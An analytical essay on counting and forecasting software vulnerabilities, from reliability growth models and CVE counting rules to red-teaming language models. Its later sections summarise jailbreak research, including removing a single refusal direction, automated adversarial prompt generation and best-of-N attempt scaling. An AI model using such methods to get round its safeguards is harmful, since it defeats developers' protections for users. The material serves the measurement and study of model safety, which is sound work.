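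With A = 0.001 per month, B = 100 and five flaws already known at release, the initial discovery rate is 0.001 × 5 × 95, or about one flaw every two months. The rate peaks at 2.5 a month after about 29 months, when half the flaws are known. By month 59, 95 flaws are known and the rate is back to one every two months. The cumulative number of known flaws follows an S-shaped curve whose second half mirrors the first.

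As p, the share of faults that are initially reachable, approaches zero, Ohba's inflection curve approaches the same form as Alhazmi and Malaiya's curve. Ohba explained the slow start by faults that hide other faults, whereas Alhazmi and Malaiya explain it by a product that few people use yet. They attribute the later flattening both to a shrinking supply of flaws and to users moving on to a newer product, so a flat curve does not necessarily mean that few flaws remain. B therefore estimates how many flaws people will find before they lose interest, which may be far fewer than the product contains.

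### Fits to three operating systems

Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted these four models and the Musa-Okumoto model to vulnerability data from three operating systems. The table compares the estimated total number of vulnerabilities for the two models in which that total is finite.

| System | Vulnerabilities known | Total, logistic | Total, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 50 | 49 | 5,630 |
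| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 118 | 125 | 5,630 |
| Windows XP | 88 | 108 | 5,629 |

Three such different products are very unlikely to have the same total. The fitted exponential curves are almost straight lines, so any large N fits about equally well if λ is small enough, and the fitting software probably stopped near its starting value. Yet the exponential model passed the goodness-of-fit test on both Red Hat and Windows XP. For Red Hat, two acceptable fits give estimates of 7 and about 5,500 undiscovered flaws.

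Only the logistic model passed the test on all three systems. Anderson's model failed on all three, and the other three models failed on Windows 95, whose curve had a pronounced S shape. The linear model did best on Windows XP, where the rate of finds was still rising. However, the test was lenient because it compared cumulative monthly totals. Each total contains all the earlier ones, so the errors are not independent. The logistic model's P-value of 0.999999 on Windows 95 is higher than even a correct model should normally achieve.

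Few people still used Windows 95 by the time of the study, so a lack of interest in finding flaws would explain its flat curve as well as a lack of flaws would.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

People who search for vulnerabilities usually justify the work by saying that it leaves fewer for attackers to find. If so, the rate of discovery in a given software version should decline as it ages. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for that decline in ICAT, a US government vulnerability index that later became the National Vulnerability Database.

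He kept programs with at least 20 recorded vulnerabilities and used the release date of the earliest version each flaw affected to estimate when it entered the code. After cleaning the data, he had 1,391 flaws. He then followed four versions and counted the flaws found in each three-month period. The table gives the slope of the straight line that best fits each version's counts and the slope's P-value, the probability of a slope at least that far from zero if the true rate were constant.

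| Version | Vulnerabilities | Change in quarterly finds, per quarter | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

None of the slopes is statistically significant. The exponential curve did no better, and it could not be fitted to the Windows NT data. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code. From 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. He then fitted one exponential curve to all the flaws, although he knew that this exaggerated depletion because recently released programs can't yet have old flaws. Even so, the curve implied that half of any set of flaws would still be undiscovered after nearly three years. Restricting the data to high-severity flaws made the decline slightly slower.

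Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, but they could not rule out a substantial decline either. For FreeBSD, the best-fitting line shows the number of flaws found per quarter falling by almost four over about three years, when the average was only about three per quarter. With 39 flaws, a decline that steep could still be due to chance.

He used the result to question whether publishing flaws does any good. Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability. If she publishes it, attackers will exploit machines whose owners are slow to install the repair, at a cost C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is a probability p that an attacker will find it independently. The attacker's secret exploitation then costs C_priv, and the cost C_pub follows once the flaw becomes public. Publication reduces the expected damage only if

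p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation does half as much damage as public exploitation, publishing a flaw reduces the expected damage only when p, the probability that someone else would find it, exceeds two-thirds. When there are so many flaws that searching barely depletes them, p is close to zero and publication does only harm. This conclusion depends on Rescorla's assumption that all the remaining flaws are equally likely to be found next, though he concedes that some are obvious enough for several people to find. The calculation also changes if a company can repair a flaw without revealing it.

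### Old flaws in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter thought better data might give a different answer. For *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), they chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security and whose code changes are all public. They merged four vulnerability databases with the project's own list and read old source code to find when each flaw first appeared. This gave them 140 vulnerabilities for the period from May 1998 to November 2005. Of these, 87 were *foundational*, meaning they were already in version 2.3 when the study began.

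Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Like Rescorla, Ozment and Schechter also applied the *Laplace test*, which checks whether events come earlier, on average, than the middle of the period. For n events in a period of length T, it calculates

(average time of the events − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

A value below −1.96 is significant evidence that the discovery rate is declining. If 100 flaws were found in 100 days, the average discovery would have to come before about day 44 to meet this threshold. The data on OpenBSD's foundational flaws met it by the end of the sixth year.

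Ozment and Schechter then tried seven reliability growth models, checking each model's fit and using the u-plot to check its one-step-ahead forecasts. Only Musa's logarithmic model passed both checks. Under this model, the rate of reports fell from 0.051 a day to 0.024. They also used it to estimate that 67.6 percent of the foundational flaws had been found, which would leave about 42. That figure is hard to accept because the logarithmic model has no finite total. If its curve continued for another seven and a half years, it would predict about 50 more finds, more than the 42 supposedly left.

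The decline in reports is well established, but its cause is uncertain. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. If researchers lost interest in the old code, reports would have fallen even with just as many flaws left to find. Missing data may also have exaggerated the decline, because when an outside supplier bundled several secret fixes into one update, the study had to count them as one flaw.

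According to the study's counts by version, the number of reported vulnerabilities fell only slightly, from 73 in the first seven release periods of about six months each to 67 in the last eight. Foundational vulnerabilities fell from 55 to 32, but those from newer code almost doubled, from 18 to 35, and offset much of the improvement. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues, 2022) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. It found that both products became less vulnerable with time, but that newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

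Rescorla's findings and those of the OpenBSD study don't flatly contradict each other. Ozment and Schechter attribute some of the difference to errors in ICAT, which often omitted old versions from the list of those affected. Rescorla knew of this problem but expected it to make depletion look faster, so it doesn't readily explain why he found so little depletion. Small samples or the choice of product could explain it. OpenBSD's developers worked unusually hard at removing flaws, and their success doesn't show that flaws were also depleted in Windows NT.

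Neither study measured effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, came closer by counting the people who contributed security fixes to open-source projects. For Mozilla, with 292 vulnerability reports, the number of contributors changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More contributors may have produced more fixes, or a surge in reports may have drawn in more contributors. Either way, the number of fixes is a poor guide to how hard each vulnerability was to find.

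### Independent tests on web browsers

Before 2012, only the inventors of vulnerability discovery models had tested them systematically. Viet Hung Nguyen and Fabio Massacci of the University of Trento tested the models on browsers, which have many recorded flaws. They reported in *An Idea of an Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) that some models did not fit the records of Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer at all, and that the evidence for others was mixed.

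In their fuller comparison, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), they judged each model by its *quality*, or how well it fits the record so far, and its *predictability*, or how well it forecasts later finds. They concluded that a simple linear model was the best choice on both counts for the first 6 to 12 months after a release, and that logistic models were better after that.

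A linear model can help a company plan its repairs for the next few months, but it has no upper limit, so it cannot estimate the total number of flaws. It is the best model during a version's first year, which is when the owner would most like that estimate. A logistic curve provides one later, although the estimate is also affected by falling interest in the version.

Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data*, noticed that almost all of Chrome's vulnerabilities seemed to date from its first versions. They checked whether each listed version contained the flaw and found several errors in the NVD. Such errors make flaws look older than they are, the opposite of the bias that Rescorla expected in ICAT.

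### Forecasts of all published vulnerabilities in 2026

Some forecasters predict the number of new entries in the CVE catalogue. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2026) forecast a median of 59,427 new entries for the year, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. This forecast of publications across all products helps security teams plan their work, but it does not estimate how many flaws any one program contains.

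In June, FIRST raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 CVEs (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). The count passed that level in September, according to *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (DefectDojo, 2026), and passed 100,000 on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a figure of 100,222 for that afternoon from the security company VulnCheck, but notes that another tracker had reached only 97,664 the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150.

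The February forecast was more accurate than the June announcement made it look. The announcement said that publications were running 46.3 percent above the earlier projection. According to *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), that figure comes from comparing the 20,293 entries published from January to April with a set of monthly forecasts that total only 43,757 for the year. Tripling the four-month count gives about 60,900 entries for the year, almost exactly FIRST's published median.

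The steep rise came later. Gamblin's revised model assumed that the existing pattern would continue and predicted 5,499 entries for August. Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 10,740.

FIRST's interval still contained the count in mid-November. If publications continued at August's rate, the year would end at about 117,000, just below the upper limit, and a slightly faster rate would exceed it. The interval allowed for such a high total because it ran from half the median to twice the median. That width limits its value for planning, since a team staffed for 30,000 entries would be overwhelmed by 117,000. But an interval based on FIRST's recent accuracy would have been far too narrow. Its yearly predictions in 2025 had an average error of 7.48 percent, which is about 4,400 entries on the 2026 median.

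### More discoveries or more complete records

Part of the rise reflects changes in reporting. Gamblin found that GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, published 4,313 entries from January to April, compared with 785 in the same months of 2025. He attributes this to a larger staff and a campaign to give CVE numbers to flaws that GitHub had already listed elsewhere. Entries from VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other organisation has claimed, rose from 26 to 837. The catalogue dates entries by publication, so an old flaw with a new number counts as a 2026 vulnerability. On this evidence, Gamblin judged in May that new discoveries were growing more slowly than the catalogue. AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026) reports a slightly different explanation from GitHub, which confirmed that its increase was spread across many reporters and projects.

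The large software makers have published more flaws too, and extra record-keeping at GitHub and VulnCheck can't explain that increase. Epoch AI (2026) counted only high- and critical-severity flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla. Before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most these organisations had published in a month was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Microsoft had averaged about 100 advisories a month before June, and *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

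AI-assisted searching is the most likely cause of most of this increase, but nobody has measured its share. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to it. By 9 November his company could credit only 442 entries, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, to Anthropic, whose models had received much of the publicity. Many other researchers and companies use AI tools, and an entry can name its finder without mentioning the tools. Epoch AI adds that people may have become more interested in looking for flaws. Better tools and greater effort would both make the curve steeper, and the catalogue does not record which tools were used or how much effort was spent.

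Attacks have not clearly kept pace with the publication of vulnerabilities. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Publications rose 105 percent in a year, but additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose 37 percent. VulnCheck found that the exploited share stayed at about 1.4 percent, which would mean that exploited flaws also doubled. The two organisations use different lists, so the effect on users is less certain than the rise in publications.

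Talos expects the surge to level off once AI tools have worked through the old code. OpenBSD's record gives this depletion argument some support, since reports of old flaws there declined, but the decline took years and newer code kept adding flaws. Better models may also find flaws in code that earlier ones have already searched. If publications fall in 2027, analysts will need records of how much searching took place to tell whether the old flaws are running out.

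## What counts as one flaw in a language model

Every discovery curve counts distinct flaws, so somebody has to decide when two failures come from the same flaw. Software engineers usually treat two failures as sharing a fault if one repair removes both. Suppose the payroll program omits 29 February, which causes errors in both payslips and holiday pay. If correcting one calendar routine stops both failures, the program had one fault. Tandem's analysts made this kind of judgement when they discarded duplicate reports.

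The test can be inconclusive. Dunham and Lauterbach found failures that disappeared when they repaired either of two faults, so nobody could assign those failures to one fault alone. But engineers can at least examine and debate the code they changed.

### How the CVE programme counts vulnerabilities

The CVE catalogue applies the repair test through written rules. Organisations that issue CVE numbers must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. Under these rules, they should give separate numbers to vulnerabilities that are "independently fixable". An earlier version, *CVE Counting Rules* from MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, explains that a programmer must be able to write a fix for that bug alone, even if the supplier chooses to repair several bugs together.

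Other rules cover the harder cases:

- If nobody is sure whether two bugs are independently fixable, they should get one number.
- If several products contain the same vulnerable code, they share one number.
- If the products don't share the code, or nobody is sure whether they do, each should get its own number.
- If one error occurs only when another does, the two count as one vulnerability.

Uncertainty about repairs therefore lowers the count, while uncertainty about shared code raises it.

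The CVE programme used to split vulnerabilities by type of error and by the versions affected, as described in MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005). The document gives an example of five bugs in one program, involving two types of error, two versions and three input parameters, which would get four CVE numbers under these rules. An analyst could also reasonably assign one number if the bugs arrived in a single report, two by type or by version, three by parameter, or five by listing each bug.

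HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, proposed counting vulnerabilities by the repair test instead of by type. Security specialists had never agreed on how to define the types, and identifying the exact type took time. Under the existing rules, five flaws of the same type in the same version, published by one person within 24 hours, received one CVE number, whereas the repair test could give them five.

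The current rules still leave much to judgement, and they allow organisations to split or merge numbers later. Databases also differ, and some create several records for one vulnerability when it affects several suppliers, according to a letter from CVE's editor published by the vulnerability database OSVDB (2006). jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) estimates that at least 4,000 of the roughly 48,000 CVE numbers assigned in 2025 do not represent distinct vulnerabilities. Its reasons include late numbering of old disclosures and different ways of dividing up the same disclosure.

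The sharpest dispute concerns the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to the kernel's documentation, its team normally assigns a number only after a repair exists, and tracks it by the code change that made the repair. Leemhuis reports in *Linux* that the weekly total rose from between four and six to about 55 when the team began issuing its own numbers. In July 2026 the team published 432 in about 31 hours. A contributor to *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), a discussion on an Openwall mailing list, suspected that very few were security problems, because the team's documentation describes assigning numbers to "any bugfix". According to an article on LWN, a Linux news site, the phrase means any fix relevant to security. The repairs settle how to divide the flaws, but people still disagree about which repairs to count.

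*Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies et al., 2025) points out that CVE numbers were originally intended only to identify vulnerabilities. This requires everyone to use the same name for the same flaw, but it matters less whether one number covers a single bug and another covers ten.

### A model with no faulty line

The repair test does not work for a language model because the test can give almost any count of flaws. A developer can add a filter that blocks only one exact prompt, so each prompt that causes a failure can be fixed separately and counted as its own flaw. The developer can also train the model to refuse every request, which removes all the harmful answers at once and makes them count as a single flaw. Most real repairs fall between these extremes.

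A programmer could add a special instruction for 29 February 2028 without fixing the faulty rule in the calendar routine. A colleague could read the code, see that rule and object that the fault remains. Nobody can yet read a language model's parameters this way and identify the part a proper repair would change.

Largely for this reason, companies keep most misbehaviour by models out of the CVE catalogue. The CVE rules forbid organisations to assign or refuse a number solely because a product uses AI. But they also advise against treating ways around "inherently imperfect" detection or protection techniques as vulnerabilities, and a company could argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests is such a technique. OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVE numbers to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not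 AI Models* argues that CVE numbers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", whereas most attacks on models exploit properties that all such models share. It allows one possible exception, for a model that somebody deliberately corrupted during training, because users can identify and replace that set of weights. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the programme's AI working group took a similar view, that most problems arise in applications built on models.

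NVIDIA sells AI products, so it has an interest in where people place the blame. But it points to a real difficulty, because a number that covered jailbreaks in general would apply to every model and wouldn't help anyone repair a particular one.

### One record and four discovery curves

Suppose testers have collected 1,000 different prompts that made a model break its rules. The table shows six ways to decide which prompts reveal the same flaw. The counts are invented.

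| Unit | Two prompts reveal the same flaw if | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | they are word for word the same | 1,000 |
| Family of prompts | one is a light rewording of the other | 60 |
| Technique | they get round the rules in the same way | 8 |
| Harmful behaviour | they produce the same kind of forbidden answer | 8 |
| Internal mechanism | they disrupt the same process inside the model | 1 |
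| Retraining step | one round of retraining stops both | 1 |

Counting by technique and counting by harmful behaviour both give eight flaws here, but they group the prompts differently. One technique might produce insults from one prompt and private information from another, and several techniques might produce the same insult.

The choice of unit also changes the shape of the discovery curve. Suppose ten of the 60 families contain 70 prompts each and the other 50 contain six each. Suppose also that five of the eight techniques account for 970 prompts, and the other three for 12, 12 and 6. If the testers found the prompts in random order, the expected numbers of distinct flaws would be as follows:

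| Successful prompts so far | Flaws by prompt | By family | By technique | By retraining step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 33 | 7 | 1 |
| 250 | 250 | 51 | 8 | 1 |
| 500 | 500 | 59 | 8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 8 | 1 |

If each prompt counts as one flaw, the cumulative count rises in a straight line, and the Goel-Okumoto model gives no finite total. If each family of prompts counts as one flaw, the count rises along a steadily bending curve and levels off near 60. If each technique counts as one flaw, the discoveries are almost complete after a tenth of the record. An analyst could therefore use the same 1,000 prompts to report either that the testers have barely begun or that they finished long ago.

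The failure rate doesn't depend on what the analyst counts as one flaw. If 1,000 of the testers' 20,000 attempts succeeded, the rate is 5 percent under any definition.

### What published studies count

Many studies avoid the problem by reporting only the share of attempts that succeed. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) used this measure to compare how often different models gave answers unfaithful to a source text. A success rate is enough for such a comparison, but it can't show whether 100 successes came from 100 weaknesses or from one.

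The variety of prompts depends on who writes them. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) note in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* that crowds of paid attackers tend to reuse templates and add little new coverage. If each prompt counted as a separate flaw, the count would rise with every reuse.

In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to download. Their program generated prompts for the model and altered the more promising ones to make new ones. The vulnerabilities fall into six categories, including reward hacking (appearing to meet a stated measure of success without doing the task properly) and misuse of tools. The researchers class 21 as high-severity and 12 as novel.

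The paper defines its metric as the number of "unique validated vulnerabilities" found per unit of time, but its main text gives no rule for deciding whether two prompts reveal the same vulnerability. Each vulnerability gets a breadth score based on how easily similar prompts can trigger it, so one vulnerability should cover many prompts. But the paper also warns that a method can score well on raw discoveries by finding many variants of the same jailbreak, which suggests that variants can count separately.

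A failure is "novel" if it differs from the starting examples, public benchmarks and known attacks. The number of novel flaws therefore depends on what others have published as well as on the model. The main text gives no cut-off for how different a failure must be.

How the new method compares with others depends heavily on what counts as one flaw. With the same number of queries, three human experts found 12 vulnerabilities, and an existing automated method called AdvPrompter found 23. If each of the six categories counted as one flaw, the new method and AdvPrompter would each have found six, and the experts five. Categories this broad hide real differences between findings, but the new method's advantage of nearly four to one over the experts appears only in the finer count.

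Companies and public bodies that collect reports of AI flaws don't share a unit either. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Mozilla's system sorts reports by the attacker's tactics, while the one run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sorts them by impact. OpenAI has one form that sorts by harm and another by type of flaw. Three of the 12 systems use no classification.

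Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It closely follows CVE's definition of a vulnerability. The definition is useful for deciding what to report but not for counting flaws, because the set could contain one prompt or 1,000.

The same attack often works on models from several companies. A researcher who finds such an attack has to report it to each company separately, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share these reports with competitors. Adding up the companies' totals would count the attack several times. Under CVE's rule for products that don't share code, the attack should have several entries, but an analyst who counts techniques would count it once.

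### The case for a coarse unit

If new attacks mostly reuse old techniques, counting each technique as one flaw could give a short and nearly complete list. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) supports this idea. It analyzed 32 papers on attacks published over two years, broke the attacks into recurring elements, and found that combinations of elements from earlier attacks could largely describe later ones.

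Anyone counting flaws in a language model has to decide whether a flaw is a single element of an attack or a combination of elements. Eight elements can form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and a model that resists each element separately may still fail when an attacker combines them.

Research on the internal workings of models suggests a still coarser unit, the mechanism that fails. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a *direction* is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models. Removing one direction from a model's internal activity largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. If all jailbreaks exploited this one mechanism, an analyst might count them as a single flaw, but there may be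 several mechanisms, because Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that control refusal. A prompt may also succeed because the model never detects that the request is harmful, and failures such as invented facts may have nothing to do with refusal.

Critics of coarse units can reply that analysts choose them after seeing the results. In the invented record, an analyst who sees the count by family still climbing after 100 successes could switch to techniques and report that discoveries have almost stopped. Any set of flaws becomes small and complete if the analyst merges enough of them. The analyst can reduce this risk by writing down the grouping rule before testing and asking a second person to sort the same prompts independently.

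An experiment could also show whether a group behaves like one software fault. Developers would retrain the model on half of the prompts that use one technique, then test it on the other half. If the success rate on the unused half fell from 40 percent to 2 percent while the rate for the other techniques stayed at 40 percent, the technique would pass a version of the repair test. If the retraining stopped only close rewordings of the prompts it used, the family would be the better unit. Heavier retraining might give a different answer, so the developers would have to report how they retrained the model.

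Identifying all eight techniques would help developers organise their work, but the model would still fail on 1,000 known prompts and probably on many others.

### Random outputs

Even counting by prompt requires deciding when a prompt works. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can succeed in some tests and fail in others. A prompt that succeeds 5 percent of the time will probably look harmless in a single test, but has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tests.

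Suppose testers try 10,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 10 percent chance of success. They will record about 1,000 successes. If they repeat the test, they will record about 1,000 again, but only about 100 prompts will appear in both lists. If they try each prompt three times and count only those that succeed at least twice, they will record about 280. All three results come from the same model, so a count of successful prompts means little unless the testers report how many times they tried each one.

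### Wrong grades

Testers also have to judge whether each answer broke the rules, and they usually use a program for this because there are too many answers to read. Purpura and colleagues describe three kinds of grader. Lists of forbidden words are easy to control but don't account for the meaning of an answer. Trained classifiers handle meaning better but perform worse on kinds of harm missing from their training examples. Language models used as judges are easy to set up and often perform well, but they also make mistakes.

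A grader's small error rate can badly distort the count of flaws when most attempts to make the model break the rules fail. If 1,000 of 20,000 answers really break the rules and the grader is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of answer, it will flag 950 real violations and 950 harmless answers, so half of the recorded flaws will not exist. Even if developers removed every real weakness, the grader would still flag about 1,000 of the next 20,000 answers, and a curve that counts each flagged prompt as a flaw would keep rising.

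Using several graders can reduce the problem. Alotaibi and colleagues used three language models and took the majority verdict. If three graders each independently made errors 5 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong only about 0.7 percent of the time and would flag about 140 harmless answers instead of 950. But models may make the same mistakes, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Alotaibi and colleagues also measured how often their graders agreed, but agreement can't reveal an error that all three make. They acknowledge that their method had trouble detecting subtle unfaithfulness that didn't openly contradict the source.

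Wei and colleagues combined automatic grading with expert checks and report 89 percent accuracy for their detector. This figure doesn't separate false alarms, which raise the count, from missed failures, which lower it. Their simplest version, which used only fixed rules, was more accurate at 92 percent, but testing with it found only 22 vulnerabilities, less than half as many as with the full system. The effect of the part of the detector that compares the meaning of answers with known failures is also unclear. Adding it lowered accuracy from 88 to 76 percent in one table, but removing it from the full system lowered accuracy from 89 to 76 percent in another.

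The category definitions also affect the grades. One of the paper's examples of data exfiltration, the unauthorised release of sensitive information, is a model that produced realistic personal details. Wei and colleagues count this as a vulnerability even if the model invented the details, because invented details could still mislead people. A grader who required a real leak would not count invented details.

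### Severity thresholds

Testers often report only serious flaws, so the total also depends on where they set the threshold. Wei and colleagues required a weighted average score of at least 7 out of 10 for the 21 high-severity vulnerabilities. Severity itself makes up 40 percent of that average, and breadth, novelty and reproducibility make up 20 percent each.

A flaw that scores 6 for severity and 8 for everything else gets 7.2 and counts as high-severity. A flaw that scores 9 for severity, 7 for reproducibility and 4 for both breadth and novelty gets 6.6 and doesn't. The second flaw is more harmful, but it misses the threshold partly because it resembles failures that others have already described.

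## Whether red-team discovery curves can be extrapolated

Once testers have agreed on what counts as one flaw and how to grade answers, they can plot a discovery curve for a language model just as they would for a payroll program. Extending that curve makes sense only if the conditions that shaped it continue. A readable curve needs:

- a frozen model, because a curve that spans a retraining describes two different systems
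- a recorded measure of effort, such as attempts or hours, because a flat curve may only mean that people stopped trying
- a stable way of choosing inputs, because testers who change their approach also change how easily they find each flaw
- a fixed grader, because a stricter or looser one changes the count by itself

Even well-documented campaigns tend to miss at least one of these. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that organisations rarely record how much an AI system has been used, so nobody can turn incident counts into rates. They also treat evidence about a system as out of date once its model, data or tools change.

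The comparison by Wei and colleagues comes closer, but their method learns from its successes, so its way of choosing inputs keeps changing. It continued to find new vulnerabilities after simpler methods levelled off. One simpler method, which used fixed templates, found 18. An analyst who saw only its flat curve would have estimated a total far below the 47 that the new method found.

Human red-teamers are even harder to treat as a constant, because they learn from failed attempts, copy one another and concentrate on whatever earns a reward.

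### Growth models applied to language models

Nobody appears to have published a study that fits a reliability growth model to the distinct flaws found in a language model and then checks the forecast, though a few works come close.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the Goel-Okumoto model to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use other software. It treats each run as a chain of random moves between states, ending in success or fatal failure. When failures are rare, its equations approach those of the Goel-Okumoto model. But it measures time in steps within a run, and nobody repairs the agent between steps, so the result describes how an unchanged agent performs, not how the number of remaining flaws falls.

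*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots what it calls discovery curves for agents. Testers try a series of strategies on each forbidden task, and the curve shows the probability that at least one has worked so far. A steeper curve means a more vulnerable agent. The curve can't be used to estimate how many flaws are left, because each task counts once no matter how many weaknesses could lead the agent to do it.

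Pan and colleagues propose applying growth models to AI by treating each retraining or rule change as a repair. They list models that account for successive versions as a topic for future research.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The best evidence that red-team results can be extrapolated concerns rates of failure. A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in the larger set from the smaller one. (The first author is Erik Jones, not the Derek Jones who criticised the lack of forecasts in software reliability.)

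Researchers can measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses might have a probability of 1 in 10,000. When a payroll program passes a test, the software tester learns only that it passed, but when a language model refuses a query, researchers can still measure how likely that query was to succeed.

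The method then has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the small sample.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the large set, and convert the score back to a probability.

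The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, in which the upper tails of many different distributions take this form. Along the line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more reductions of a quarter bring it to 3.9, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is a p of about 0.02, or about one success in 50 tries.

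Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with the results for the larger set. The table gives the average errors, converted from logarithms to factors, alongside the errors of a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample.

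| Quantity forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries, from a sample of 1,000 | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The errors varied widely around the 50-fold average. About 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses averaged less than two percentage points. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error, and only 34 percent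 of those for the worst query were too low, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method.

Most of these tests saved computing time by using the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. A smaller test on one model generated at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a telling keyword anywhere in them. In that test, the average error for the worst query was only about 1.5-fold.

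In another test, which involved no attackers, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as a business might write, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, for instance a bid for more power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

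All these results depend on drawing the small and large sets from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kind of query changes or attackers adapt. Their largest sets were tiny compared with the number of queries in real use, although the researchers expect the line to extend further. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to some unfamiliar type that succeeds 90 percent of the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none, in which case its ten highest scores would contain no sign of the type. A deployment of 100,000 queries would have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one.

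### Why success rises as a power law

Another regularity appears when a program keeps attacking the same requests. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 automated attempts at each of 159 harmful requests on the leading models of that year. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41 percent of the requests had succeeded at least once after 100 attempts and 78 percent after 10,000. If S is the share that has succeeded after k attempts, the results for many models came close to

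−ln S = ak^(−b)

where a and b are constants. A curve through the two Claude figures has a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −ln S almost in half.

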